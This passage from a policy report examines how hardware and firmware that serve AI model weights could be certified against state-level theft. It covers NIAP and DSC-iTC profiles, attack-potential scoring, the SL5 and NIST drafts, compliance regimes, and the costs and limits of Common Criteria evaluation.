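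Support for enclaves is optional. A vendor that claims support must follow a standard from the Open Mobile Terminal Platform, a forum that mobile network operators created. Evaluators check that the vendor has described the enclave's protections and that the manual explains how to use it, but NIAP prescribes no tests of the enclave itself.

The profile has two use cases for servers. The first is for a server in a physically secure data centre and adds audit logs and administrator authentication. The second is for sites that cannot provide such protection, or whose owners want more, and adds requirements to detect and resist physical tampering. An AI company should prefer the second, but both use the same level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1, which covers a search for publicly known flaws and resistance to a Basic attacker. NIAP gives the example of a flaw that only an expert with an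 electron microscope could exploit. The evaluator may write a justification instead of testing for it, even though a state attacker would have the necessary expertise and equipment.

### Nine assumptions and a state attacker

NIAP makes nine assumptions about how people build, deliver and operate the platform. A state could exploit every one of them.

| NIAP assumes that | A state could |
|---|---|
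| The platform's administrators act in the owner's interest | Bribe, threaten or plant an administrator |
| The hardware is not hostile when the manufacturer assembles it, and nobody alters it before delivery | Intercept the shipment. A document from the NSA, which also runs NIAP, described its staff doing this to servers and routers; journalists published it in 2014 |
| Developers and others in the build process are not hostile | Break into the build system, as Russian intelligence did at the software company SolarWinds in an operation that came to light in 2020 |
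| The manufacturer's root signing key is secure | Steal the key and sign its own firmware. In 2023, a criminal gang published firmware-signing keys stolen from the hardware maker MSI |
| The roots of trust (the components on which every other check depends) contain nothing malicious | Infiltrate or coerce the company that makes them |
| Someone has set the server up correctly | Pay an installer to leave a debugging function switched on |
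| The manufacturer fixes known flaws promptly and administrators install the fixes | Use a flaw that nobody else has found |
| The site provides the physical protection that the use case calls for | Recruit a guard |
| Other people with physical access are not trying to subvert the machine (in some use cases) | Send in a technician or a cleaner |

These assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary buyer. As NIAP notes, a product cannot protect itself during its own development, and most companies are at greater risk from known flaws than from intercepted deliveries. But for an AI company worried about an attack by a state, these assumptions exclude many of the methods the state would try first.

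NIAP also has to link each assumption to a security objective for the product's operational environment. It links the assumptions about the manufacturer's key, the supply chain and the build process to the objective of having a trustworthy platform administrator. The customer's administrator controls none of these. This may be a drafting shortcut, but the objective assigns no task to anyone at the manufacturer.

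A more demanding security target could turn some of the assumptions into requirements. With a working enclave, which a laboratory can test, the AI company no longer has to trust the data centre's administrators with its weights. An EAL4 evaluation also covers the security of the vendor's development sites, whereas NIAP limits its checks on development to what an end user can see. Tamper-evident packaging and random inspections would make it riskier for an attacker to intercept the machine in transit.

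The chip maker's keys and the roots of trust are harder to evaluate. NIAP admits that it assumes the roots of trust are sound because nobody can verify their integrity. The outline above likewise assumes that the chip maker's attestation keys are secure. If a state steals one, it can forge an attestation that the key manager will accept as genuine, and the key manager will then release the key to the weights. An evaluation can examine how the chip maker guards its attestation keys, but it cannot show that no copy exists.

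### Whether other profiles fill the gaps

NIAP refers vendors of other products to other profiles. The profile for virtualisation systems covers the separation of virtual machines, and so attacks by one tenant on another. The profile for operating systems covers the separation of users. Switch vendors have to use the profile for network devices. Each would cover part of what the platform profile omits, but none is about a program that loads a model onto accelerators.

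For keys, the relevant document is DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025). Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories and the American and British certification authorities contributed to it. A dedicated security component is hardware with its own firmware that stores and uses keys for a larger device. A security chip on the server's main board could qualify, and so might a key store inside an accelerator. A free-standing key manager would not, because DSC-iTC requires the component to be embedded in a larger system. The threats it lists include probing the hardware and deliberately causing faults in it, which are both realistic for a machine that holds valuable keys.

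DSC-iTC assumes that the device's owner is not an attacker, and that nobody will have prolonged, unsupervised physical access. These assumptions suit a phone whose owner wants to protect his own payment details. But a rented server belongs to the data centre, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as a possible attacker with complete control of the machine outside the enclave. A component certified under this profile might protect the AI company's keys from an outsider, but the certificate would not show that it protects them from the data centre.

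The profiles are also difficult to combine. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can sometimes claim several profiles in one evaluation, but NIAP allows no others alongside its platform profile. It does let the vendor exclude drive encryption or a dedicated security component from the server's evaluation if a laboratory evaluates that part under a separate profile. This saves the vendor work but does not mean that the server as a whole is examined more deeply.

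DSC-iTC planned for reuse and asks for a description of the component's interface for composite evaluations. But its profile also uses AVA_VAN.1 and requires exact conformance, so the chip would need a second, deeper evaluation before it could support a strong claim about the server.

A diligent vendor could therefore collect certificates for the platform, the virtualisation system, the operating system, the drives and the security chip, and buy certified switches. But no laboratory would have tested the accelerators' memory protection, the links between accelerators or the program that decrypts the weights, and no one would have tested the assembled machine by attacking it.

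### Scoring a state operation

Under the stricter security target with AVA_VAN.5, suppose a state wants the weights on this server. It buys accelerators of the same model, and specialists in chips, firmware and cryptography study them for eight months with stolen design documents and purpose-built equipment. They find a firmware flaw that gives access to the protected memory, then use it against the real server through a hijacked management account. The table compares the score for this attack with that of a much simpler one, in which a bribed administrator of the AI company's cloud account changes the key manager's access policy and decrypts the stored weights. Both scores are illustrative, and evaluators might differ by several points.

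| Factor | Firmware attack | Policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 (more than six months) | 0 (less than a day) |
| Expertise | 8 (experts in several fields) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 (critical) | 3 (restricted) |
| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 7 (bespoke) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 49 | 7 |

The firmware attack scores far above 24 points, the highest score that AVA_VAN.5 covers, so the server could contain this flaw and still pass. NIAP's profile covers attacks only up to 9 points.

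The conclusion does not depend on generous scoring. Points measure what an attack needs, which may be less than the attacker uses. If the team could have succeeded with public documents, specialised equipment and easy access, the total would fall to 32, which is still above the scale's "High" band. But if the work also needed only three months, the total would fall to 23, and an AVA_VAN.5 laboratory that found the flaw would have to fail the product.

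AVA_VAN.5 would therefore close some of the cheaper routes to the weights and force a state to use more expensive ones. This probably matters more against RAND's OC4 attackers, who run over a hundred operations a year and can hardly give each one eight months of a specialist team's time. An OC5 operation is, by definition, a high enough priority to get that time. But if many companies use the same accelerator, even an OC4 attacker might find the eight months worthwhile, because one flaw could give access to many servers.

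The policy change scores only 7 points, within reach of a Basic attacker, although the score leaves out the effort of recruiting the administrator. The laboratory evaluating the server would not score this attack, because the key manager is outside the boundary and the security target lists its proper operation as an assumption. A state able to bribe the administrator would have no reason to spend eight months on firmware. To bring the attack into the evaluation, the vendor would have to include the key manager in the boundary and require, for example, two people to approve every policy change. The state would then have to recruit both people or find a flaw in the key manager.

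## What do security rules for AI data centres ask to be certified?

Before paying to have a machine that serves model weights evaluated, a vendor would want to know whether any customer or regulator will require the certificate. Several organisations have begun writing security rules for AI data centres, and older rules for government computers cover some of the same machines. Most of these rules require practices, such as vetting staff or logging access, but a few require products that an independent laboratory has evaluated, mainly encryption products.

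### The SL5 standard

The most demanding of the new documents is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and to reach that level of protection within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that runs the project, gives three to six months. The task force updated the draft in June but kept the version number at 0.1.

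The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The firmware attack scored in the previous section, with one team and eight months, would be much smaller. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA contributed to the work, though the task force says contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

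The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that NIST maintains for American government systems. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, adds guidance and fills in blanks that NIST leaves to each organisation. For example, control SC-29 requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for components of its choice. The task force chose network encryptors, which encrypt traffic between sites, and requires at least two from different suppliers on every link. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can see from the overlay what it would have to add.

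The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing shielded buildings and adding security features to new chips. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, the full set of controls starts from the Department of Defense's impact level 6, which combines FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253 (controls for national security systems) and two other sets of requirements.

The task force itself sets a level of independent validation only for encryptors. Each must use a cryptographic module with at least Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3. A Level 3 module must erase its secret keys if someone opens its covers. FedRAMP also requires validated modules but accepts lower levels. The two encryptors work in series, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's firmware still has to break the other's.

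This requirement does little to protect the weights themselves. Under the standard, the machines that use the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of the network, not the hardware enclaves described earlier. Weight enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and anything too large for the cap on outbound traffic has to travel on encrypted physical media. A full set of weights should therefore never pass through the encryptors, which protect other valuable material, such as research code and experimental results.

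Level 3 may not be enough even for that. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors, known as Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The task force lists the choice between Level 3 and Type 1 as an open question. It also asks whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several validated encryptors in series.

### No requirement for Common Criteria

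The task force does not require a Common Criteria evaluation of any product. ISO 15408 (the Common Criteria) appears only in NIST's background notes to control SA-17, as a source of information on security architecture. The task force's own guidance on SA-17 refers readers to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk.

The overlay leaves out two stricter requirements that were available. SP 800-53 includes an optional control, SA-4(7), which limits purchases of commercial security products to those evaluated against a NIAP-approved protection profile, if one exists for that type of product. The overlay uses the parent control, SA-4, to put security features into contracts for accelerators, but it omits SA-4(7). The task force took its two-supplier rule from the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, in which agencies protect classified data with two layers of commercial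 encryption. That programme also requires Common Criteria evaluation of the products, but the task force did not adopt that requirement. A complete SL5 standard might still include one like it, because the standard will build on the rules for national security systems.

For now, the AI company does most of the checking itself.

| Subject | What the SL5 standard requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
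| Network encryptors | FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 | An accredited laboratory, then NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Accelerators | Tests on a sample before acceptance | The AI company |
| Buildings | Construction based on ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence material | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring | The AI company |
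| Suppliers | Continuous assessment against a common baseline | The AI company |

The company could hire outsiders for the work in the last four rows but does not have to. For buildings, this differs greatly from government practice, in which a government official accredits rooms that hold intelligence material. The task force asks whether a company's approval of its own building gives meaningful assurance.

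When accelerators arrive, the company tests whether the host can read their protected memory, whether their attestations are valid and whether they reject unsigned firmware. These tests show that the functions work. Unless the company has negotiated access to the design files, its testers have a description of the chip but no source code, roughly like an EAL1 laboratory, and would be unlikely to find a flaw that took a state's specialists eight months to discover. Their one advantage over a Common Criteria laboratory is that they test chips from the actual delivery. Together with the X-ray and electrical inspections that the task force also recommends, these tests might reveal that someone tampered with a shipment, which no certificate for the chip's design could show.

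Leaving out Common Criteria is easier to defend for SL5 than it would be for a lower level. Even AVA_VAN.5 covers only attackers far weaker than one with 1,000 people and several years, so an evaluation could only supplement the isolation and inspections that the task force requires. An evaluation would still be worth having, because those measures depend on accelerators whose design no independent party is required to examine.

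### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST's own work on AI data centres is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe threats and possible solutions as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST published the draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. It follows from the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to a related project.

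The draft adapts NIST's earlier model of a scientific supercomputer and divides an AI data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the accelerators, and so the readable weights.
- The storage zone contains the weight files and the training data.
- The access zone receives users' requests and moves data in and out.
- The management zone is where administrators configure and monitor everything else. It connects to each server's management controller over a separate network.

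Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats. An attacker who takes over a management controller may be able to move from it to the server, and malicious code in the start-up firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Researchers have also used a technique called Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses neighbouring memory cells, to flip bits in GPU memory and make models much less accurate.

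Some other threats come from people with legitimate access, such as employees who copy weights and customers who train an imitation on a model's answers. When several customers share a data centre, the model's owner, its users and the operator all have reasons to distrust one another, which Guo and Tomlinson call a "trust dilemma". The draft also covers reliability problems, such as chips that miscalculate without reporting an error.

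The proposed solutions are general:

- stronger protection for the access zone
- extensive logging and monitoring
- fresh authentication and authorisation for every request, combined with confidential computing and hardware roots of trust
- human approval of critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- workflows that survive hardware failures
- security and verification as part of the design from the start

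None of the six requires an independently evaluated product. "Verification" here means testing, monitoring and compliance checks while the data centre is being developed and operated. Logs can help establish what an attacker did, but they can't be used to find a firmware flaw that nobody has used yet. Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as "inherently trusted" and don't propose that an outsider examine it. NIAP makes a similar assumption, that the root of trust contains nothing malicious.

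NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early October. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal commentary, warns that NIST's publications often become contract terms. SP 800-53, for example, already binds government contractors through federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP. If NIST's final guidelines call for evaluated products, agencies could require their suppliers to use them without a new law.

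### Gaps in existing standards, and work on SL3

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, examines how well SP 800-53, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and other widely used standards fit a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. FAI concludes that these standards work well for their intended uses but were not designed with AI training in mind. Ordinary data centres inspect traffic as it enters or leaves. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between accelerators, in volumes that make inspection far less practical. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the weights from which they can resume an interrupted training run. FAI finds that existing standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.

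FAI's point about hardware matters most for certification. Accelerators, network cards and switches bring firmware into the trusted computing base, but so few companies make the AI-specific parts that buyers have little bargaining power. Buyers who cannot insist on better security features will probably also struggle to insist on an evaluation, which requires the maker to show a laboratory its design documents.

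According to FAI, operators must currently treat AI clusters like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls. FAI recommends an overlay on the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53, much as the SL5 task force does. An overlay could require operators to guard their checkpoints and isolate their management controllers, but it would not produce evidence about a chip's internals. The standards named in FAI's summary are control catalogues, risk frameworks and audit schemes, and do not include the Common Criteria.

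RAND is working on a standard for SL3. NIST (2026) lists a talk by Jair Aguirre, "RAND SL3 Standard", in the programme of its July workshop on AI data-centre security. The same session covered the SL5 overlay and a standards framework from NIST's AI centre. RAND does not appear to have published the SL3 standard, so it is unclear whether the standard will call for evaluated products. It could be useful sooner than the SL5 standard, because OpenAI and Anthropic are probably close to SL3 already and an auditor could use it to check.

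RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. These facilities would use one-way data diodes and formal methods. The paper advises their designers and sets no certification requirement.

### What binding rules require

The strongest legal requirement for evaluated products applies to American national security systems, which include those that handle classified information. Under a policy called CNSSP 11, agencies must buy commercial security products for these systems through NIAP's process. An agency that runs an AI model on a classified network therefore needs evaluated products for functions such as network security, where NIAP has a suitable profile. NIAP's new platform profile might bring the server's hardware and firmware under the same policy, though the profile only requires protection against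 a Basic attacker. An AI company's own data centre is not normally a national security system, however valuable the weights it holds.

FedRAMP applies more widely, to cloud services that federal agencies use. It requires FIPS-validated cryptography but no Common Criteria evaluation of the accelerators or the server. A provider can meet this requirement without using a validated module for its own weights.

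In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not require the machines to be certified. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they state which attackers their security should stop and choose suitable measures. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer from the evaluation organisation METR, draws mainly on the code. It sets SL3 as the minimum goal and includes encryption of the weights. A company could adopt the whole policy without buying any evaluated products.

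The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. An optional cybersecurity certificate under an EU scheme can serve as evidence of compliance with these rules. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from European standards bodies dated May, contains more detailed cybersecurity specifications for AI systems.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring certificates. From December 2027, certain products sold in the EU, including firewalls and the software that separates virtual machines, will need an outside assessment. The European Commission may also make certification compulsory for hardware devices with security boxes, which could include a sealed key manager. An accelerator with security functions might fall into a lower class, where makers can assess their own products if they follow approved standards.

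American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and then to follow what they have published. Developers choose the measures themselves. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach. Neither law requires a certificate for a system that holds weights.

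### Who sets the rules and who checks

Other dangerous or sensitive industries have had binding security rules for much longer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American compliance regimes in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps in security remained.

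Who checks compliance varies by industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the security rules for American nuclear plants and sends its own inspectors, who also stage mock attacks. The Department of Health and Human Services writes the rules for patient data, but it often investigates only after a complaint or a breach. The Department of Homeland Security inspected high-risk chemical plants until July 2023, when Congress let its authority lapse.

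Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe three possible compliance regimes for AI and a fourth option with no such regime. The last column gives their rating of the security each option would achieve.

| Approach | Who sets the requirements | How checking works | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, under a law passed by Congress | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High |
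| Authorisation for federal use | An AI extension of FedRAMP, under White House budget office policy | Audits by a third-party assessor; vulnerability scans | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Third-party audits, then review by a committee | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No formal checks | Low |

Mitch and colleagues suggest government-led regimes with strict standards if policymakers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if they take a milder view of the risks. The ratings are judgements, since no such regime exists for AI, but the reasons behind them are plausible. A company that dislikes the conditions for federal work can decline it, and a consortium that sets demanding rules may lose members. Only the government-enforced approach covers every high-risk developer and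 explicitly includes protection against states, but it would also impose the highest costs on the industry.

All three regimes would certify a company or its service, but they could still use product certificates, as FedRAMP does with FIPS validation. The auditor then relies on the laboratory's work and checks that the company uses the evaluated version as the product's instructions require. Without such a certificate, even government penetration testers would have limited means of judging an accelerator. They could attack one company's installation for a few weeks, but they would need the chip maker's cooperation to read the firmware's source code.

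## What does thorough checking cost, and why can it never be exhaustive?

Suppose an accelerator's firmware contains a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, a memory address and a set of permissions, and decides whether to allow the access. Each number has 2^64 possible values, so the function has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years. No laboratory can test even this one function completely, and a server runs many thousands of functions.

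### Why faster testing doesn't solve the problem

The number of cases to test doubles with every extra bit of input. At a billion tests per second, a tester could check every input to a function of one 32-bit number in under five seconds. A function of two 32-bit numbers would take 585 years, or seven months on a thousand machines. For two 64-bit numbers, no realistic number of machines is enough. Many real functions have even more cases, because their results also depend on stored data and the order of earlier requests.

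Testers can try a random sample instead. If a function passes a billion random tests, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion. This is good evidence against accidental faults, as long as the inputs in daily use resemble the random ones. But an attacker chooses the inputs. If a saboteur has added a back door that opens for a single pair of 64-bit numbers, ten years of random tests at a billion a second would have about one chance in 10^21 of finding it.

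Accidental faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Ganssle's *Getting it Right* cites IBM research in which a third of software faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to appear. A company with 5,000 machines might wait over a year to see such a fault once. An attacker who has found the fault in the source code can set up the conditions that trigger it.

### What evaluators do instead

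Evaluators sort inputs into groups that the product should treat alike, then test a few from each group and the values at the edges. If the firmware accepts files of up to 4,096 bytes, they might try an empty file, an ordinary one, one of exactly 4,096 bytes and one of 4,097. This works well if the code does treat the inputs in each group alike. Evaluators who can read the code are more likely to notice when it doesn't, for example if it handles files above 1,024 bytes differently.

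They also set coverage targets, such as testing every interface or every module. These targets count parts of the product, so meeting them reveals little about how those parts work in combination. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has over a billion possible paths, but two tests are enough to take every decision both ways.

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes the same gap from experience as an evaluator in an American laboratory. The tests prescribed in protection profiles form "a list, not a matrix", so evaluators switch on one feature at a time. They might check that a device can resume an interrupted connection and, separately, that it rejects a revoked certificate. No prescribed test covers resuming a connection after its certificate has been revoked.

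Many security functions are meant to prevent something from happening, which makes them awkward to test. The evaluator has to attempt the forbidden action, check that the product blocks it, and establish that it was blocked for the right reason. Some failures cannot be triggered from outside the product. To check that a device detects a failure in its source of random numbers, a laboratory may need a modified version from the vendor, so it tests something slightly different from the product on sale. An evaluator would probably face the same difficulty in checking whether an accelerator erases its memory after a hardware fault. Patel worked in one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about how common these problems are.

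Design review can cover far more cases than testing. If evaluators have good grounds to trust the hardware to give only one module access to the keys, they don't have to test every other module for leaks. Their conclusion applies to all inputs, including those nobody thought to try.

In a directed attack, evaluators guess where the product is weak and try to exploit that weakness. This is the closest they come to imitating a real attacker, but it depends on someone thinking of the right attack. Patel recalls a certified card PIN entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

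### What laboratories charge and how long they take

*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the American scheme. Each vendor negotiated a price with one of ten accredited laboratories. The price depended on the laboratory, the assurance level and how much of the product the vendor included in the evaluation. A product whose security functions sat in a few modules could cost less to evaluate because the laboratory had less to examine. Around the same time, laboratories gave NIAP the figures for EAL2 and EAL4 in the table below.

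More recent figures rarely separate the levels. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) and *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) both put the average cost of a certification at $250,000, in nearly identical words, so they should probably count as one estimate. Patel writes that certification costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, an undated online guide for buyers, gives a wider range without explaining where it comes from.

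The best-known case at the upper levels is INTEGRITY-178B, an aircraft operating system that Green Hills Software took through an EAL6+ evaluation. A company director gave the cost and duration in *Green Hills Software obtains EAL6+ operating system security certification*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics.

| Evaluation | Reported cost | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2, mid-2000s | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
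| EAL4, mid-2000s | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |
| Average across levels, 2022 | $250,000 | – |
| Range across levels, TrustAtlas | $100,000 to over $1 million | Often 12 to 24 months |
| EAL6+, INTEGRITY-178B, 2008 | "Millions of dollars" | Over three years |

American consumer prices have risen by roughly two-thirds since the mid-2000s, so the old EAL4 range is about $500,000 to $1.25 million in today's dollars, close to the top of the TrustAtlas range. Evaluating a server at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the combination suggested earlier for a machine that serves weights, would probably cost more, partly because the evaluators would destroy expensive accelerators while attacking them.

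Certification times are hard to compare because laboratories and vendors measure different periods. According to GAO, laboratories counted from signing the contract to the end of testing, while vendors counted from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said six months would be ideal but 10 to 18 months was common.

### The vendor's own costs

*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* divides the cost of certification into the vendor's internal costs, its external costs, the laboratory's fee and the certification body's fee. The $250,000 average covers the whole certification lifecycle, but the studies don't break it down into these four parts. It is also unclear whether such averages include the cost of engineers' work to redesign a product so that it can pass.

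Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors need about six months to prepare the documents before testing can begin. Vendors who keep their documents up to date spend less on later evaluations. One laboratory had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. NIAP officials said that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes in the product, although a vendor could also drop the faulty feature from the evaluation. Dropping the feature saves the vendor the cost of the repair, but a buyer may not notice that the certificate does not cover it.

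Redesigning a product can cost much more than documenting it. Patel notes that a vendor sometimes discovers during an evaluation that its product lacks a function the protection profile requires, and everyone then waits for new firmware. If the missing function belongs in an accelerator's circuits, the maker has to manufacture a new version of the chip. And if a supplier refuses to document a part, such as a random-number generator, the vendor cannot buy that evidence from the laboratory.

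Much of the work can come before the evaluation. Green Hills Software (2008) says it began working on strict assurance standards in 1999. Its security evaluation began in April 2005 (Green Hills Software, 2005) and ended in 2008. A company starting from an ordinary commercial product would probably need closer to nine years than three to reach EAL6.

### Where the $1,000 line comes from

*Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, cites an "industry rule of thumb" that EAL6 costs $1,000 per line of code. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, by group member Klein, cites a 2004 conference paper for the figure.

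In *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World*, Hart (2004), a Green Hills employee, argued that military radios should not run Linux, which competed with his company's INTEGRITY operating system. He wrote that Green Hills had validated INTEGRITY to the highest level of an aviation safety standard and was having it certified to EAL6 or EAL7, and that "costs of such validations approach $1000 per line of code". He gave no accounts or line counts to support this figure. The security evaluation did not formally begin until the following April, so the figure cannot be a measured cost of a completed EAL6 evaluation. It also combines safety and security work.

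Later sources disagree about what the $1,000 a line covers. Klein treats it as the cost of evaluation and concedes that comparing it with the lower cost of seL4's proof is "not entirely fair". Heiser (2023), in the university lecture *Verification and seL4*, credits the figure to Green Hills and applies it to everything from design to certification. If Heiser is right, a vendor who has already written the code would pay less than $1,000 a line to have it evaluated.

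The seL4 group has also used a figure ten times as high. Heiser (2009), in *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, put an EAL6 certification of the 8,700-line kernel at $87 million, or $10,000 a line. Ganssle reported the same rate from the group in October 2009 and compared it with Green Hills' $1,000. The group's *Proof Statistics* page now gives $8.7 million for the kernel. Both organisations had an interest in a high number, which Green Hills could use to argue that a large rival product was impossible to certify and the seL4 researchers could use to make their proof look cheap.

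Aviation costs provide a partial check. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-verification tool, puts work at the strictest level of aviation certification at about $100 per line, with engineers completing 3 to 12 lines a day. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year in total, as Ganssle assumes, that pace works out to roughly $75 to $300 a line. EAL6 adds formal models and a search for strong attacks, so a cost several times higher is plausible. Green Hills' statement that EAL6+ cost "millions of dollars" would also fit a kernel of a few thousand lines at $1,000 each, but it comes from the same company, so it isn't independent evidence.

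Better data exists for LOCK, a secure system designed for an older and comparably strict standard, because an American government contract required detailed time records. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) used those records. No such records seem to be public for an EAL6 operating system. The $1,000 rule is probably good enough to tell a $10 million project from a $100 million one, if the code is small and its designers intended from the start to have it evaluated.

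### Applying the rule to larger programs

The table applies the rule to four sizes of program. It also shows how much labour the money would buy at Ganssle's $200,000 a year, and the cost as a share of a $50 billion data centre. Most 2025 estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, including the chips, are between $35 billion and $60 billion.

| Code | Lines | Cost at $1,000 a line | Person-years | Share of a $50 billion data centre |
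|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernel | 10,000 | $10 million | 50 | 0.02% |
| Large component | 1 million | $1 billion | 5,000 | 2% |
| AMD's open driver for its graphics chips and accelerators | About 5 million | $5 billion | 25,000 | 10% |
| Linux kernel | About 40 million | $40 billion | 200,000 | 80% |

The Linux figure dates from early 2025 and includes comments and blank lines, and the code has grown since. AMD's driver is part of Linux, and most of its lines are automatically generated lists of hardware registers. A server needs only a fraction of Linux, since much of the code supports other hardware. Hart put even a cut-down version for small devices at hundreds of thousands of lines, which would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to check.

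Linux and the driver are both inside the trusted computing base in the designs, described earlier, whose enclave is a whole virtual machine.

Only the first row gives a usable estimate. The rule assumes that each additional line costs the same to check, but evaluators also have to consider how parts of the program affect one another. If an average function has 50 lines, a 10,000-line kernel has 200 functions and about 20,000 pairs of functions. A million-line program has 20,000 functions and about 200 million pairs, so a hundred times as much code gives ten thousand times as many pairs. Most pairs can't interact in a well-partitioned program, but nearly all of the Linux kernel's code runs with full access to the machine, so a mistake in one driver can corrupt data belonging to any other part.

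In its present form, Linux also could not meet EAL6's demands for simple internals and a complete mapping between design and code at any price. Hart points out that thousands of people have contributed to Linux and that it has very little formal design documentation. Developers also release a new version every nine or ten weeks, so an evaluation lasting several years would end with a certificate for code that few people still ran. Spending the $40 billion would therefore not produce an EAL6 Linux. To satisfy the standard, the developers would have to replace most of Linux with something much smaller.

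### What runs out first

The fees would not be a serious obstacle for an AI company. If the owner of a $50 billion data centre spreads the cost over five years, the $10 million for a small kernel equals about nine hours of that cost. Even a few evaluations at $1 million each would be a small part of the budget. However, *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* finds that cost discourages companies with small budgets and low-margin products, which could include a supplier of management-controller firmware. The AI company could pay for the supplier, if the supplier were willing to show its code to a laboratory.

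Delay costs much more than the evaluation. On the same assumptions, each month that the data centre stands idle costs over $800 million, so nobody will leave one idle while waiting for a certificate. Chip makers release new accelerators every year or two. If an evaluation as long as INTEGRITY-178B's began when a chip went on sale, it would finish after the chip's successor had arrived. To avoid this, the maker would have to involve the laboratory during the design, before knowing how well the chip would sell.

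Skilled evaluators are also hard to find quickly. GAO reported that in a single year NIAP lost about ten of the validators who review laboratories' work, and that new validators needed 12 to 24 months of training. The number of products in evaluation had risen from about 20 to 142 in under four years. According to GAO, the NSA itself had to do the part of any testing that went above EAL4. These figures are old and come from one country, but high-level evaluation of an accelerator would need people who understand both chip attacks and AI hardware, and few evaluators are likely to have had reason to learn both. A determined buyer could pay to train more of them over several years.

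Complexity is the tightest limit on checking the largest parts of a weight-serving machine, because more money, time and staff do not make the code simpler. Hart cites an NSA estimate that a kernel should have no more than a few thousand lines to be verified successfully. According to Heiser's 2023 lecture, the NSA concluded in 2010 that commodity hardware was also too complex to validate to this standard, and today's accelerators are far more complex than the processors of that time.

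Designers can reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks and must never let data pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines, but the designers assume that these copies are hostile. The device's security depends on the small kernel underneath and one trusted program of about 2,000 lines. At $1,000 a line, checking the kernel and that program would cost about $11 million instead of billions. A weight server could use the same approach for its network and storage software, which never needs access to readable weights. This is harder for the accelerator, because it has to hold the weights in readable form, and only its maker can simplify the firmware and circuits that protect them.

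## Can mathematical proof replace exhaustive checking?

Once designers have cut the trusted code to a few thousand lines, they can formally verify it as well as test it. They write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step.

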